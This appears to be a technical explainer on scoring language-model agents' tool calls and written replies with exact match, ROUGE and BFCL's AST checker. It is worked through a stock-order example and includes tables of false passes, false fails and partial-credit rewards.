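# Exact match and ROUGE for scoring the tool calls and written answers of language models

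## What exact match and ROUGE measure

Exact match and ROUGE are automatic measures that compare a program's output with a reference text, which someone prepared in advance as correct. Exact match is 1 if the two texts are equal and 0 if they differ. ROUGE ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the texts share more words or sequences of words. Exact match comes from research on question answering, and ROUGE comes from research on summarisation.

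Developers now also use exact match and ROUGE to score agents, which are language models that can act through other software. An agent produces tool calls, which a program executes exactly as written, and written answers, which a person can understand in many wordings. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a library for building agents. Its *Evaluation Criteria* lists exact match for tool calls and ROUGE-1, the simplest form of ROUGE, for written answers.

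### A stock order

One small task will serve as the example throughout. A user asks an agent to buy 150 shares of Omega Industries. The agent, which has the stock's symbol and price from earlier in the conversation, produces this line:

`place_order(order_type="Buy", symbol="OMEG", price=457.23, amount=150)`

It then reports to the user: "I bought 150 OMEG shares for you at 457.23 dollars each."

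The `place_order` line is a tool call, a request by the model to run a named function with given arguments. An argument is one named value in the call, such as `amount=150`. A tool can be any functionality that the developer tells the model about; OpenAI's *Function calling* guide mentions looking up the weather and refunding a lost order. The model only writes the request, and the software around it runs the function.

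*HyFunc* (Liao, Lou and Xiong, 2026) defines the task as follows. Given a user's query q and a set of available functions F, the model must produce a sequence of calls A = [f₁(a₁), …, fₘ(aₘ)], where each f is a function from F and each a is its set of arguments. The paper also points out that once the model has chosen a function, the function's name, the brackets and the argument names are a fixed template, and only the values depend on what the user wants. In the stock order, those values are "Buy", "OMEG", 457.23 and 150. Two orders for quite different purchases will therefore share most of their text.

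The template comes from a schema, which lists a tool's arguments, their types and their defaults. `place_order` is one of the trading tools in BFCL, a function-calling benchmark from *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training agents, includes the full schema. The order type and symbol are strings, the price is a decimal number, the amount is a whole number, and a call must supply all four. Other tools in the same set have optional arguments. For example, `get_transaction_history` takes a start date and an end date, which both default to "None", and a call may leave out either.

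To score the agent, someone has to write down the output it should have produced, called the reference. For the tool call, the reference is the `place_order` line above. For the report, suppose it is "Your order for 150 shares of Omega Industries was placed at $457.23."

References can be inconsistent. In the BFCL example that *TRACE* prints, one reference call reads `get_available_stocks('Technology')`, without the argument's name, while the calls around it name their arguments. A model that writes `get_available_stocks(sector='Technology')` has made the same request in different characters. Normalisation deals with such differences by rewriting the output and the reference into a common form before comparing them. For a tool call that could mean filling in the missing name, and for prose it usually means removing differences of case and punctuation.

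### Exact match

Write o for the output, r for the reference and n for whatever normalisation the scorer applies. Then:

```
EM(o, r) = 1   if n(o) = n(r)
EM(o, r) = 0   otherwise
```

With several references, an output scores 1 if it equals any of them. The score for a whole test set is the average, usually given as a percentage.

The agent's order is identical to its reference, so it scores 1. It would score 0 if the agent had written `amount=151` or had sold the user's entire holding in another company, because exact match gives no partial credit for near misses. This is mostly an advantage for an order that a broker's software will execute as written. Exact match can also score a trajectory, the ordered list of tool calls that an agent makes during a task. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines a metric that gives a trajectory 1 if it has the same calls as the reference in the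 same order, and 0 otherwise.

Exact match was easier to apply to question answering. *SQuAD* (2016), the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of text from the article, such as a date, a name or a noun phrase, so a system has little room to paraphrase. SQuAD's version of exact match ignores punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and accepts an answer that matches any of those given by several people.

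Even so, people's answers to the same question often failed to match. The dataset has at least three answers to each test question. The second served as a human's attempt and the rest as references, which gave a human exact match score of 77.0%. Most mismatches came from words that made no real difference, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

For this reason *SQuAD* also has a more lenient score, which treats the two answers as bags of words and measures their overlap. "Monsoon trough" scores 0.67, compared with 0 under exact match, because both of its words appear in the longer answer, which has four words once "the" is removed. The humans scored 86.8% on this measure. It is calculated in the same way as ROUGE-1, except that it removes articles.

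### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in a 2004 workshop paper as a way to compare machine-written summaries with human-written ones. Exact match was of no use for this because two good summaries of the same article are almost never identical. Google's Python package *ROUGE score* replicates the results of Lin's Perl program, but according to its documentation, some other Python versions give different numbers for the same texts. ROUGE scores are therefore hard to compare unless the program used is named.

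ROUGE is a family of scores. ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words. In general, ROUGE-N compares n-grams, runs of n consecutive words:

```
m         = sum, over each distinct n-gram g, of
            min(count of g in output, count of g in reference)
precision = m / number of n-grams in output
recall    = m / number of n-grams in reference
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
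```

The minimum in the first line limits the matches from repeated words. The reference report contains "shares" once, so an output of "shares" repeated four times would get one match and a precision of one quarter. F1 can also be calculated as twice m divided by the total number of n-grams in the two texts, which is easier to do by hand.

Lin named ROUGE for recall, but *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) explains why neither recall nor precision is enough alone. Padding does not lower recall, so an output that copied the reference and then rambled for a page would have a recall of 1. Precision favours brevity, and the one-word output "shares" would have a precision of 1. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. The general form, F-beta, is (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), and a β above 1 gives recall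 more weight.

ROUGE-L drops the fixed length. It uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its precision is the length of that list divided by the number of words in the output, and its recall is the same length divided by the number of words in the reference. A worked pair in Google Cloud's *Evaluate Summarization* is "police killed the gunman" and "police kill the gunman". The longest common subsequence is "police the gunman", three words out of four, so ROUGE-L is 0.75. (With stemming, an option that strips word endings before the comparison, "killed" becomes "kill" and the score rises to 1.)

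A program finds the subsequence by working through the two texts from the beginning. Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i words of one text and the first j words of the other.

```
L(i, j) = 0                             if i = 0 or j = 0
L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1               if word i equals word j
L(i, j) = max( L(i−1, j), L(i, j−1) )   otherwise
```

If the two current words match, the program adds one to the length of the best list for the words before them. If they do not match, it tries dropping each word in turn and keeps the longer list. The value for the two complete texts is the answer.

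Google's package has two versions of ROUGE-L. The sentence-level version treats each text as one sequence. The summary-level version treats each line as a sentence, compares the sentences of the two texts pair by pair and combines the results. Both versions give the same score for a one-line report.

### The report scored by hand

The agent's report gives the same stock, number of shares and price as the reference. For now, we count it as a correct paraphrase, though a strict reader might object that placing an order is not yet buying, and BFCL's trading tools distinguish open orders from completed ones.

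ROUGE works on tokens, the pieces into which a program cuts a text. The version of ROUGE that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, wraps around Google's code treats capitals and small letters alike. By default, the version in Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* replaces every character that is neither a letter nor a digit with a space and then splits the text at the spaces. Under these rules the two reports become:

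- Reference, 13 tokens: your, order, for, 150, shares, of, omega, industries, was, placed, at, 457, 23
- Output, 12 tokens: i, bought, 150, omeg, shares, for, you, at, 457, 23, dollars, each

They share six tokens: "for", "150", "shares", "at", "457" and "23". "Omeg" and "omega" are different tokens, as are "you" and "your". ROUGE-1 F1 is therefore 2 × 6 / (12 + 13) = 0.48.

For ROUGE-2 the output has 11 adjacent pairs and the reference has 12. Only "at 457" and "457 23" occur in both, which gives 2 × 2 / (11 + 12) = 0.17.

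Finding the longest common subsequence for ROUGE-L requires only the six shared tokens, because a token that occurs in only one text cannot be part of a common subsequence. The table applies the rule above to these tokens, with the reference down the side and the output along the top.

| | 150 | shares | for | at | 457 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| for | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
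| shares | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| at | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 457 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 23 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The bottom right cell holds the length of the longest common subsequence, 5. The missing word is "for", which comes before "150 shares" in the reference and after it in the output, so a common subsequence can't contain both. ROUGE-L F1 is 2 × 5 / (12 + 13) = 0.40.

| Measure | Shared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
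|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 6 words | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2 pairs | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-L | 5 words in order | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Exact match is 0, and no reasonable normalisation would change that.

Some of this overlap arises only because the tokeniser split the price at the decimal point, so one correct price counted as two shared words and one shared pair. A tokeniser that kept 457.23 whole would give scores of 0.43, 0.10 and 0.35 for the same two sentences. Stemming would make no difference here.

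The choice of reference matters more. Suppose the test also accepted "You bought 150 shares of OMEG at 457.23 each." The output shares nine tokens with this sentence, which gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.82. Lightning AI's version can report either the best score across the references, 0.82, or the average score, 0.65. Rudd and colleagues recommend several varied references for each response, largely for this reason.

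Against the single original reference, the report has a ROUGE-1 of 0.48, so it would fail a common kind of test that requires a minimum score. The sample settings in Google's *Evaluating Agents with ADK* require at least 0.5. This would be a false fail, meaning that the scorer rejects a correct output. The same tutorial lists as a drawback that ROUGE-1 fails when an agent phrases the same idea differently.

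The opposite error is a false pass, in which the scorer accepts a wrong output. Rudd and colleagues illustrate it with two candidate summaries of the Apollo 11 mission. One keeps the reference's phrasing but says the astronauts went to Mars and collected "Martian samples". The other describes the Moon landing correctly in different words, such as "moon rocks" for "lunar samples". Under the counting rules above, the Mars summary shares 31 tokens with the reference and has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.68. The correct summary shares 23 tokens, six of which are "the", and has an F1 of 0.45. It uses "moon" twice, but only one use counts because the word appears once in the reference. A pass threshold of 0.5 would accept the Mars summary and reject the correct one.

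### Scorers that do not compare wording

Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* still pairs ROUGE with summarisation and exact match with questions whose answers appear in a given text, which were their original uses. An agent's work only partly resembles either task, and developers can also use two other kinds of scorer.

A state check tests what the calls changed. In this example, it tests whether the user's account now holds one order to buy 150 shares of OMEG at 457.23. According to EvalScope's *BFCL v3*, BFCL runs a state check at the end of each turn in its longer conversations. An LLM judge is a language model used to decide whether an output is correct. ADK offers one that checks whether a reply means the same as its reference.

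## Choosing a scorer for each part of an output

The stock order and its report contain several kinds of content, and no single scorer suits all of them. A developer can instead choose a scorer for each field, meaning one argument of a tool call, one written passage, or one fact inside a passage. Three questions settle most cases:

1. Does a program or a person read the field?
2. How many different values would be right?
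3. What does one wrong token cost?

The reader of each part of an output is the person or program that has to interpret it. When an agent sends an email through a tool, it supplies an address and a body as arguments. Mail software interprets the address, so one wrong letter sends the message to the wrong person or prevents delivery. The software passes the body along unchanged to the person who opens the email, who can understand it in many wordings.

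Whether exact match is workable depends on how many values would be correct for that part of the output. If only one is correct, exact match is the obvious choice. If a few are correct, the developer can list them all as references or normalise them to a single form. A summary has too many correct versions to list, so its scorer has to compare wording, as ROUGE does, or meaning, as an LLM judge does.

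ROUGE gives every token the same weight, so a field needs its own score when a wrong token in it would do much more harm than one in the surrounding text. For example, a token that could reverse a trade, such as "buy" or "sell", needs its own check even if everything around it can vary freely.

### Nine kinds of field

| Field | Reader | Right values | Cost of one wrong token | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
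| Identifier, such as `symbol="OMEG"` | Program | One | Shares in the wrong company | Exact match |
| Fixed option, such as `order_type="Buy"` | Program | One | The opposite trade | Exact match |
| Amount, such as `amount=150` | Program | One number | An order ten times too large | Exact match on the number |
| Date, such as the start of a transaction history | Program | One day, sometimes in several formats | The wrong records | Exact match after converting the format |
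| Unordered list, such as an email's recipients | Program | One set of items, in any order | A missing or unintended recipient | Exact match ignoring order |
| Search query | Program | Many | Usually little | Similarity of meaning |
| Body of an email sent by a tool | Person | Very many | Little for most words, a lot for some facts | LLM judge, with exact checks on the facts |
| Summary | Person | Very many | Little for most words | ROUGE as a rough check, or an LLM judge |
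| Price quoted in a summary | Person | One number, in a few formats | A user misled about money | Exact match on the number |

A developer who scored every tool call with exact match and every written answer with ROUGE would score some fields in both incorrectly. An agent may paraphrase some tool call arguments, such as search queries and email bodies, but it must not change the price in the report, which is part of a written answer.

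IBM's *Overview*, a guide to testing agents built with the company's software, describes a framework that lets developers choose how to match each argument of a tool call. In its examples, a username has to match exactly, while the query "time off schedule" is accepted in place of "time off schedule information". Arguments without a setting are matched exactly by default. That seems safer, because developers can inspect a failed test and find that the scorer was wrong, but they are less likely to check a test that passed. For a written reply, the reference includes a list of key terms, which in the example contains only a date.

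A few arguments have values that no one can know in advance, such as a session token that the software generates during the test. IBM lets the developer leave these arguments out of the comparison.

For identifiers, what the tool requires matters more than what a person would accept. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *API-Bank*, found models passing a company's name to a tool that required its stock code. A broker would understand "Omega Industries", but a program that looks up "OMEG" may fail to find the company. They also found dates in formats that the tools could not parse. A scorer that converts every date to a common form would accept those calls, so a scorer should convert only between formats that the tool can read.

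The right amount can depend on data that changes. The order's price of 457.23 is right only if the price tool returns 457.23 during the test, so a live market feed would soon make the reference out of date. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by recording the results of external searches once and returning them in every test.

The values in a list don't show whether their order matters. It matters for the stops on a delivery route, for example, but not for the recipients of an email. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) ignores order when comparing simple lists, but requires each item to appear the same number of times in both. It also treats "Illinois" and "IL" as equally correct in a call that calculates sales tax, which would be right for another tool only if that tool accepts both.

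### What happens when the scorers are swapped

Agarwal and colleagues use the running example of a stock order to show that even a small error can matter. Their wrong versions sell the shares instead of buying them, use a price of 557.23, or order 1,500 shares. ROUGE-1 gives all three the same score, which is only slightly lower than the score for the correct order.

Under the report's counting rules, the correct call has 12 tokens: place, order, order, type, buy, symbol, omeg, price, 457, 23, amount, 150. If "Buy" is changed to "Sell", the two calls still share 11 tokens, so ROUGE-1 is 2 × 11 / (12 + 12) = 0.92. The call for the opposite trade would therefore pass a threshold of 0.8. It would also pass under ROUGE-L (0.92) and ROUGE-2 (0.82).

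| Call compared with the reference | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | At least 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sell" instead of "Buy" | No | 0.92 | Yes |
| Price of 557.23 | No | 0.92 | Yes |
| Amount of 1500 | No | 0.92 | Yes |
| "Sell" and an amount of 1500 | No | 0.83 | Yes |
| Price and amount exchanged | No | 1.00 | Yes |
| Sell 9 shares of ZETA at 12.50 | No | 0.58 | No |
| `place_order("Buy", "OMEG", 457.23, 150)` | Yes | 0.74 | No |

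The last call omits the argument names but makes the same request as the reference, assuming the function takes the arguments in that order. It scores lower than every wrong call in the table except the one with no correct values. Swapping the price and the amount gives a perfect score because ROUGE-1 ignores word order. So no threshold could accept the correct call and reject all the wrong ones.

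The problem is worse for longer calls, because replacing one token in a call of k tokens gives a ROUGE-1 of (k − 1)/k, which is at least 0.8 for any call of five tokens or more. Seven of the 12 tokens in the stock order belong to the fixed template, so an order with every value wrong still scores 0.58, more than the 0.48 that the agent's correct report received.

Agarwal and colleagues came to the same conclusion when they trained *Switchcraft*, a router, which is a small model that decides which language model should handle each request. For the training data, they had to mark a large number of tool calls from eight language models as right or wrong. They considered BLEU, an overlap measure from machine translation, and other text similarity measures, but rejected them because a wrong call can score high, for example when its arguments are in the wrong order, and a correct call can score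 low because of cosmetic differences. They give no error rates, but the stock order shows both kinds of error under ROUGE.

They used AST matching for most of the labels instead, parsing each call and comparing the function name and arguments part by part. When two strings of several words differ after normalisation, their checker still uses a small language model to compare their meanings, and accepts a similarity of at least 0.85. This works for a search query, but a company's name can also have several words, and a name with a similar meaning may belong to a different company.

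Exact match is a poor scorer for written answers because it gives 0 to any answer that isn't identical to the reference. The agent's correct report scored 0 for this reason. Google's tutorial on testing a customer service agent includes four more cases in which the agent made the expected tool calls but its reply wasn't identical to the reference. Exact match would have given all four replies a 0.

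### Calls and replies in API-Bank

API-Bank was an early benchmark that scored tool calls and replies by different measures. Li and colleagues built 73 working tools and had annotators write 314 dialogues containing 753 tool calls. They counted a call as correct if it made the same database queries or changes as the reference call and returned the same result. This is closer to a state check than to exact match, because a call can be written differently from the reference and still be correct. They scored the replies with ROUGE-L.

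The models are now several generations old, but the results show how far the two scores agree:

| Model | Correct calls | Rank | ROUGE-L of replies | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.2% | 1 | 0.391 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 47.2% | 2 | 0.427 | 1 |
| Lynx-7B | 39.6% | 3 | 0.379 | 3 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 16.4% | 4 | 0.219 | 4 |
| Alpaca-7B | 15.2% | 5 | 0.032 | 6 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 0.6% | 6 | 0.081 | 5 |

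The rankings are similar, with 13 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order. One of the two exceptions is the top pair, which matters most to a developer choosing a model. A developer using ROUGE-L alone would have picked GPT-3.5, but on the hardest tasks, which required planning several calls and finding the right tools, GPT-3.5 got 22% of the calls right and GPT-4 got 70%.

The scores agree less on the easiest tasks, where the model already had the descriptions of the tools it needed. Lynx got 50% of those calls right and GPT-4 got 64%, but Lynx had the higher ROUGE-L score, at 0.43 against 0.37. Li and colleagues made Lynx by training Alpaca on dialogues in API-Bank's format, so its replies may have scored well partly because they matched the style of the references.

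The results show that a score for replies is a poor substitute for a score for calls, but they don't prove that ROUGE-L ranked the replies wrongly. One prompt asks for a call, and a separate prompt supplies a call and asks for the reply, so a model could be better at one task than at the other. Checking the ROUGE-L ranking would require human ratings of the replies.

### ADK's default pair

According to ADK's *Why evaluate agents*, the library requires 1.0 for exact matching of the trajectory and 0.8 for the ROUGE-1 of the final reply when a developer specifies no criteria. The sample settings in ADK's list of criteria use the same thresholds. Exact matching is the default for trajectories, but ADK also has two looser options.

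ADK's ROUGE-1 score is F1, although its documentation describes a check of how many of the reference's words are in the reply, which would be recall. MLflow, a model evaluation platform that can run ADK's scorers, describes the score as the F-measure, another name for F1, and a result in Google's tutorial confirms this. In an example about wireless headphones, the agent's 18-token reply shares 14 tokens with a 23-token reference. The tutorial reports a score of 0.68, which matches F1, whereas recall would be 0.61.

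ADK recommends the pair for regression tests, which check whether a change to an agent has altered behaviour that used to be correct. Both measures are fast and always give the same result for the same texts. However, an agent's wording varies even when nobody has changed the agent. In Google's tutorial, the developer saves a reply about a refund as the reference and then runs the same agent again. It makes the same tool calls, but the new reply has a ROUGE-1 of 0.56. The other three replies score between 0.55 and 0.68. All four pass at the tutorial's threshold of 0.5 but would fail at the default of 0.8.

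Some correct paraphrases still fail at a lower threshold. The tutorial's example of a wrongly rejected reply is "I've gone ahead and returned the money to your card", where the reference is "The refund has been processed successfully." The tutorial gives the score as 0.45, which is still below its suggested threshold of 0.5. The actual ROUGE-1 score is 2 × 1 / (6 + 11) = 0.12, because the two sentences share only the word "the". The tutorial also suggests an LLM judge, which suits this case better.

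ADK's default pair of scorers also divides the output into calls and replies, but doesn't divide either any further. The refund tool in the tutorial takes an order number and a reason. The order number has to be exact, but "arrived damaged" would be as good a reason as "damaged". With exact matching, that harmless difference would give the whole turn (one exchange between the user and the agent) a trajectory score of 0.

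The same division allows replies with wrong facts to pass. If the agent had quoted 210 dollars for the headphones instead of 120, its score would have dropped only from 0.68 to 0.63, which still passes at the tutorial's threshold. Wrong replies can also pass at the stricter default threshold. One of ADK's sample tests asks an agent to turn off a device in a bedroom, and the reference reply is "I have set the device_2 status to off." The same reply ending in "on" would share eight of nine tokens, score 0.89 and pass, while the correct reply "Device_2 in the bedroom is now off" would score 0.47 and fail.

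## Matching the arguments of one tool call

Exact match on the text of a tool call rejects calls that differ from the reference only in quotation marks, spacing or argument order. AST matching ignores these differences because it compares the parsed calls part by part. Patil and colleagues developed the method for BFCL to score calls to thousands of functions. The scorer never runs the functions, so it can check a stock order without a working brokerage system. *Notation Matters* (2026), a comparison of data formats for agents, adds that AST matching avoids the cost of an LLM judge and the variation in its verdicts.

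### How BFCL checks a call

The steps below follow the code in Llama Stack's *feat*, a change that added BFCL v3 and its checker to Meta's toolkit for building AI applications. In this code a reference gives a list of accepted values for each argument. The stock order would look like this:

```
place_order
    order_type: ["Buy"]
    symbol:     ["OMEG"]
    price:      [457.23]
    amount:     [150]
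```

An empty string in a list means that the model may omit the argument. For a transaction history with no end date, the list could be `["None", ""]`, which accepts either the default value or no value.

The checker first parses the model's whole output as code. A correct order that begins "Sure, here is the call:" fails at this point, so the score partly measures whether the model keeps to the format. The parser also ignores values passed without an argument name. `place_order("Buy", "OMEG", 457.23, 150)` therefore reaches the next step with no arguments and fails, although it makes the right request.

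Some BFCL tests check that the model makes no call when none of its tools is suitable. The code for these tests treats any output that it can't parse as no call, so a model that tried to place an order but forgot the closing bracket would pass.

After parsing, the checker confirms that there is exactly one call and that its function name is identical to the expected one, including capitals. It then checks that every argument the schema marks as required is present. Next, it fails the call if the model supplied an argument that is missing from either the schema or the reference. A call can therefore fail because it includes an optional argument that the tool would accept but the reference's writer didn't think of.

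Each supplied argument must also have the right type. The checker accepts a whole number where the schema asks for a decimal, but not the reverse, so `amount=150.0` fails if the schema asks for a whole number. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the benchmark for a UK government testing library, includes a question about a die that rolls a six 60% of the time. The user asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls, and the reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. Under AST matching, `p="60%"` would fail because it is a string. `p=60` would pass the type check but fail the next step, which compares values.

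The checker accepts a number only if it equals one of the accepted values. It normalises strings from both the call and the reference before comparing them. Finally, it fails the call if any argument in the reference is missing from the call, unless the reference marks that argument as optional with an empty string.

| Change to the stock order | Same request? | Result | Deciding step |
|---|---|---|---|
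| Arguments in a different order | Yes | Pass | |
| `symbol="omeg"` | If the tool ignores case | Pass | |
| `order_type="Sell"` | No | Fail | Value |
| `amount=1500` | No | Fail | Value |
| Price and amount exchanged | No | Fail | Value |
| `amount="150"` | If the tool converts strings | Fail | Type |
| Extra argument `note="urgent"` | If the tool ignores it | Fail | Unexpected argument |
| No argument names | Yes | Fail | Required argument |

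AST matching rejects both the "Sell" order and the order with swapped numbers, which passed under ROUGE-1. It would still reject them if the calls were ten times as long.

### What happens to punctuation

Descriptions of BFCL's string comparison differ. Agarwal and colleagues write that it ignores only differences in case. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, includes a prompt for an LLM judge to apply BFCL's standard. The prompt tells the judge to ignore case only in strings that aren't identifiers, and to allow some conversion between strings and whole numbers.

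The code in Llama Stack differs from both descriptions. It converts every string, including identifiers, to lower case and removes spaces and seven punctuation marks: the comma, full stop, slash, hyphen, underscore, asterisk and caret. The reason, according to a comment in the code, is that a model shouldn't lose marks for writing "April 1,2024" instead of "April 1, 2024".

Code is better evidence than a description of it, although Agarwal and colleagues may have run a different version. Their examples don't show whether the comparison ignores spaces. For instance, "15 June" and "15th June" differ with or without their spaces.

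Removing punctuation prevents many false fails but also causes false passes. The dates "1/11/2024" and "11/1/2024" both become "1112024", so the checker treats January 11 and November 1 as the same date. The addresses "ann.lee@example.com" and "annlee@example.com" also become identical, as do "1.5" and "15" if the tool takes its numbers as strings. The price in the stock order is unaffected because the schema makes it a number. A developer reusing this code would do better to parse dates as dates and compare identifiers without removing anything.

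### The same checker on other datasets

Agarwal and colleagues found that BFCL's checker worked well on the data it came with and badly on the other datasets they used for Switchcraft, so they wrote a revised version. They then scored the same GPT-5.3-chat outputs with both versions.

| Dataset | Entries | BFCL's checker | Revised checker | Accepted only by revised | Accepted only by BFCL's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
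| BFCL, single-turn | 2,351 | 84.13% | 86.73% | 67 | 6 |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 43.99% | 88.46% | 37,277 | 2 |
| ConFETTI | 506 | 0.00% | 53.16% | 269 | 0 |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.35% | 82.32% | 39,302 | 323 |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.73% | 86.49% | 2,531 | 139 |
| All | 155,611 | 35.08% | 85.84% | 79,446 | 470 |

About half of all the entries changed from wrong to right because of the scorer alone. Glaive and xLAM-60K make up 92% of the total, so the overall figures mostly describe those two datasets, but the gap is at least 26 points on every dataset except BFCL's own. ConFETTI's score of exactly 0 is the clearest sign of a fault in the scoring, since a strong model would be expected to get at least a few of 506 calls right. (ConFETTI also had wrong references, which are a separate problem.)

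BFCL's own data probably avoided this problem because its developers designed the references and the checker to work together. The references can list alternative values, mark arguments as optional and use type names that the checker supports. Data converted from other sources often lacks these features. Published BFCL scores may therefore be roughly right, but the same checker could mark a large share of correct calls as wrong when a developer applies it to a company's own tools.

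The revised score of 85.84% is the share of calls that the new checker accepts, which may differ from the share that are correct. Agarwal and colleagues tested the checker with unit tests, a manual review of randomly chosen entries and an LLM judge, but they don't report its error rate. Some of the 79,446 newly accepted calls could be wrong, but others were identical to the reference, and BFCL's checker had wrongly rejected them.

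### Five causes of false fails

Agarwal and colleagues traced the rejected calls to five weaknesses in the checker. They don't say how many calls each weakness affected, so it isn't clear which one is most important to fix.

The simplest case is list order. In one example, the model searched for books with the keywords `["haunted house", "mystery"]`, and the reference listed them in the opposite order. BFCL's checker rejects this call because it compares lists item by item. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), a paper on training models to call functions, also describes this rule. The revised checker accepts the call because it ignores order in simple lists.

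That repair would be wrong for a list such as `[10, 50]` that gives a minimum and maximum price, so someone has to record which lists have a meaningful order. For lists of structured records, such as courses with their grades, the paper describes the checker as comparing them as sets in the main text but as multisets in the appendix. Sets ignore repetition, so under the first description a purchase of two identical mugs would match a purchase of one.

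Omitted defaults cause a different kind of false fail. A model called `top_players_by_matchmaking(limit=50)`, and the reference also had `page=0`. The tool's description gives 0 as the default page, so the two calls do the same thing. BFCL's checker failed the shorter one because the reference didn't mark `page` as optional. The revised checker reads the default from the tool's description and accepts the omission if the default equals the reference value.

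This repair relies on the description being accurate. If the tool's developers had since changed the default to 1 without updating the text, the call would fetch a different page of players and still pass. The repair that Agarwal and colleagues describe also covers only arguments that the model omits. If the model writes `page=0` and the reference leaves it out, Llama Stack's code rejects the call for having an unexpected argument.

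String formats are harder because the scorer has to decide which differences matter. In one example, the model gave a birth date as "1990-05-15T00:00:00", and the reference had the same string with a "Z" at the end, for Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The revised checker converts both to one form. Agarwal and colleagues regard the two strings as the same instant, but in ISO 8601, the standard for such timestamps, a time without a zone is local time. The difference hardly matters for a birth date, but it would be seven or eight hours for a meeting booked by a user in California.

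Putting strings into a common form doesn't make "15 June" equal to "15th June", so the revised checker falls back on comparing meanings when the reference contains a space. DistilBERT, the small language model it uses for this, turns each string into a vector, a list of numbers that represents roughly what the text is about. The checker then calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors u and v:

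```
similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)
```

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, and the checker's threshold of 0.85 applies to this number. Dates in words, street addresses and people's full names go through this test, but "Buy", "Sell" and "OMEG" don't because they are single words. A fallback that accepts "15 June" for "15th June" also has to reject "16 June", and a similarity threshold doesn't guarantee that it will. Agarwal and colleagues had a related problem elsewhere in the project when they tried using cosine similarity between requests to choose a model, because it couldn't separate requests that were easy to confuse. They don't report how many calls passed only because of the fallback.

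A simple way to avoid some false matches is to reject any pair of strings that contain different numbers. This check would not catch a wrong name, so the fallback is safest when the developer limits it to free text such as search queries.

BFCL's checker can crash on nested objects, which are arguments that contain further named values. An example is a call to `sync_salesforce_data` whose one argument holds the login details for two services. The model's version was identical to the reference, but the schema gave the argument's type as "object", the usual name in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing data. BFCL calls this type "dict", as the schema for the die question in Inspect Evals shows, and its checker's table of types has no entry for "object" or "number".

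In Llama Stack's version, the surrounding code catches the crash and records it as "Invalid syntax", as though the model had written a malformed call, so a developer who read only the error log would try to fix the model.

The fix adds the missing types and checks nested objects level by level. The innermost values must also match the reference, because a schema check alone would accept the wrong customer's login details, which have the right structure. This comparison must skip the usual string normalisation, since API keys that differ only in capitals or hyphens are different keys.

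The last cause is an ambiguity in the reference format. BFCL puts accepted values in a list, so a list of lists can mean either several acceptable lists or one argument that is itself a list of lists. In the example, `find_common_elements` finds the numbers that three lists have in common. The model supplied all three lists correctly, but BFCL's checker treated the reference as three alternative answers and checked for a call with just one of them.

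Under the rules in Llama Stack's code, this mistake makes the correct call fail and lets a call that contains only `[2,3,4,6,7]`, the second of the three lists, pass. The revised checker uses the schema to treat the inner lists as alternatives only if the argument should be a flat list, so it depends on the schema describing the list's items correctly. For a new test set, storing the accepted values under a separate name, such as `accepted_values`, is more reliable because their meaning then never depends on the shape of the data.

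Even with all five repairs, a model's wording of its arguments can affect its score. On Glaive, the revised checker gave GPT-5-nano 86.98% and the larger GPT-5-mini 83.94%. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this gap partly to GPT-5-mini's tendency to paraphrase arguments. If the tools would have accepted some of those paraphrases, part of the gap comes from the scorer.

### Partial credit

BFCL's checker gives a call 1 or 0. Other scorers give credit for each correct argument. Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, used such a score to train models from the Qwen3 family. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from correct examples, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from the scores of its own attempts. For one call, their argument score is:

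```
argument score = (reference arguments matched / reference arguments)
                 × max(0, 1 − 0.25 × extra arguments)
```

A call with three of its four arguments right and one extra argument scores 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. Any call with four extra arguments scores 0.

For a single call, the full reward is 0.2 for output that parses, plus 0.3 for the right function, plus 0.5 times the argument score. The table applies both formulas to the stock order.

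| Call | Argument score | Full reward | BFCL's strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Correct, with one extra argument | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0 |
| "Sell" instead of "Buy" | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0 |
| "Sell", with one extra argument | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0 |
| All four values wrong | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

These rewards are close to the ROUGE-1 scores for the same errors, 0.92 for the opposite trade and 0.58 for an order with every value wrong. Both measures give credit for the parts of a call that are easy to get right. The argument score is also the same for an order to sell as for a correct order with an unnecessary note attached.

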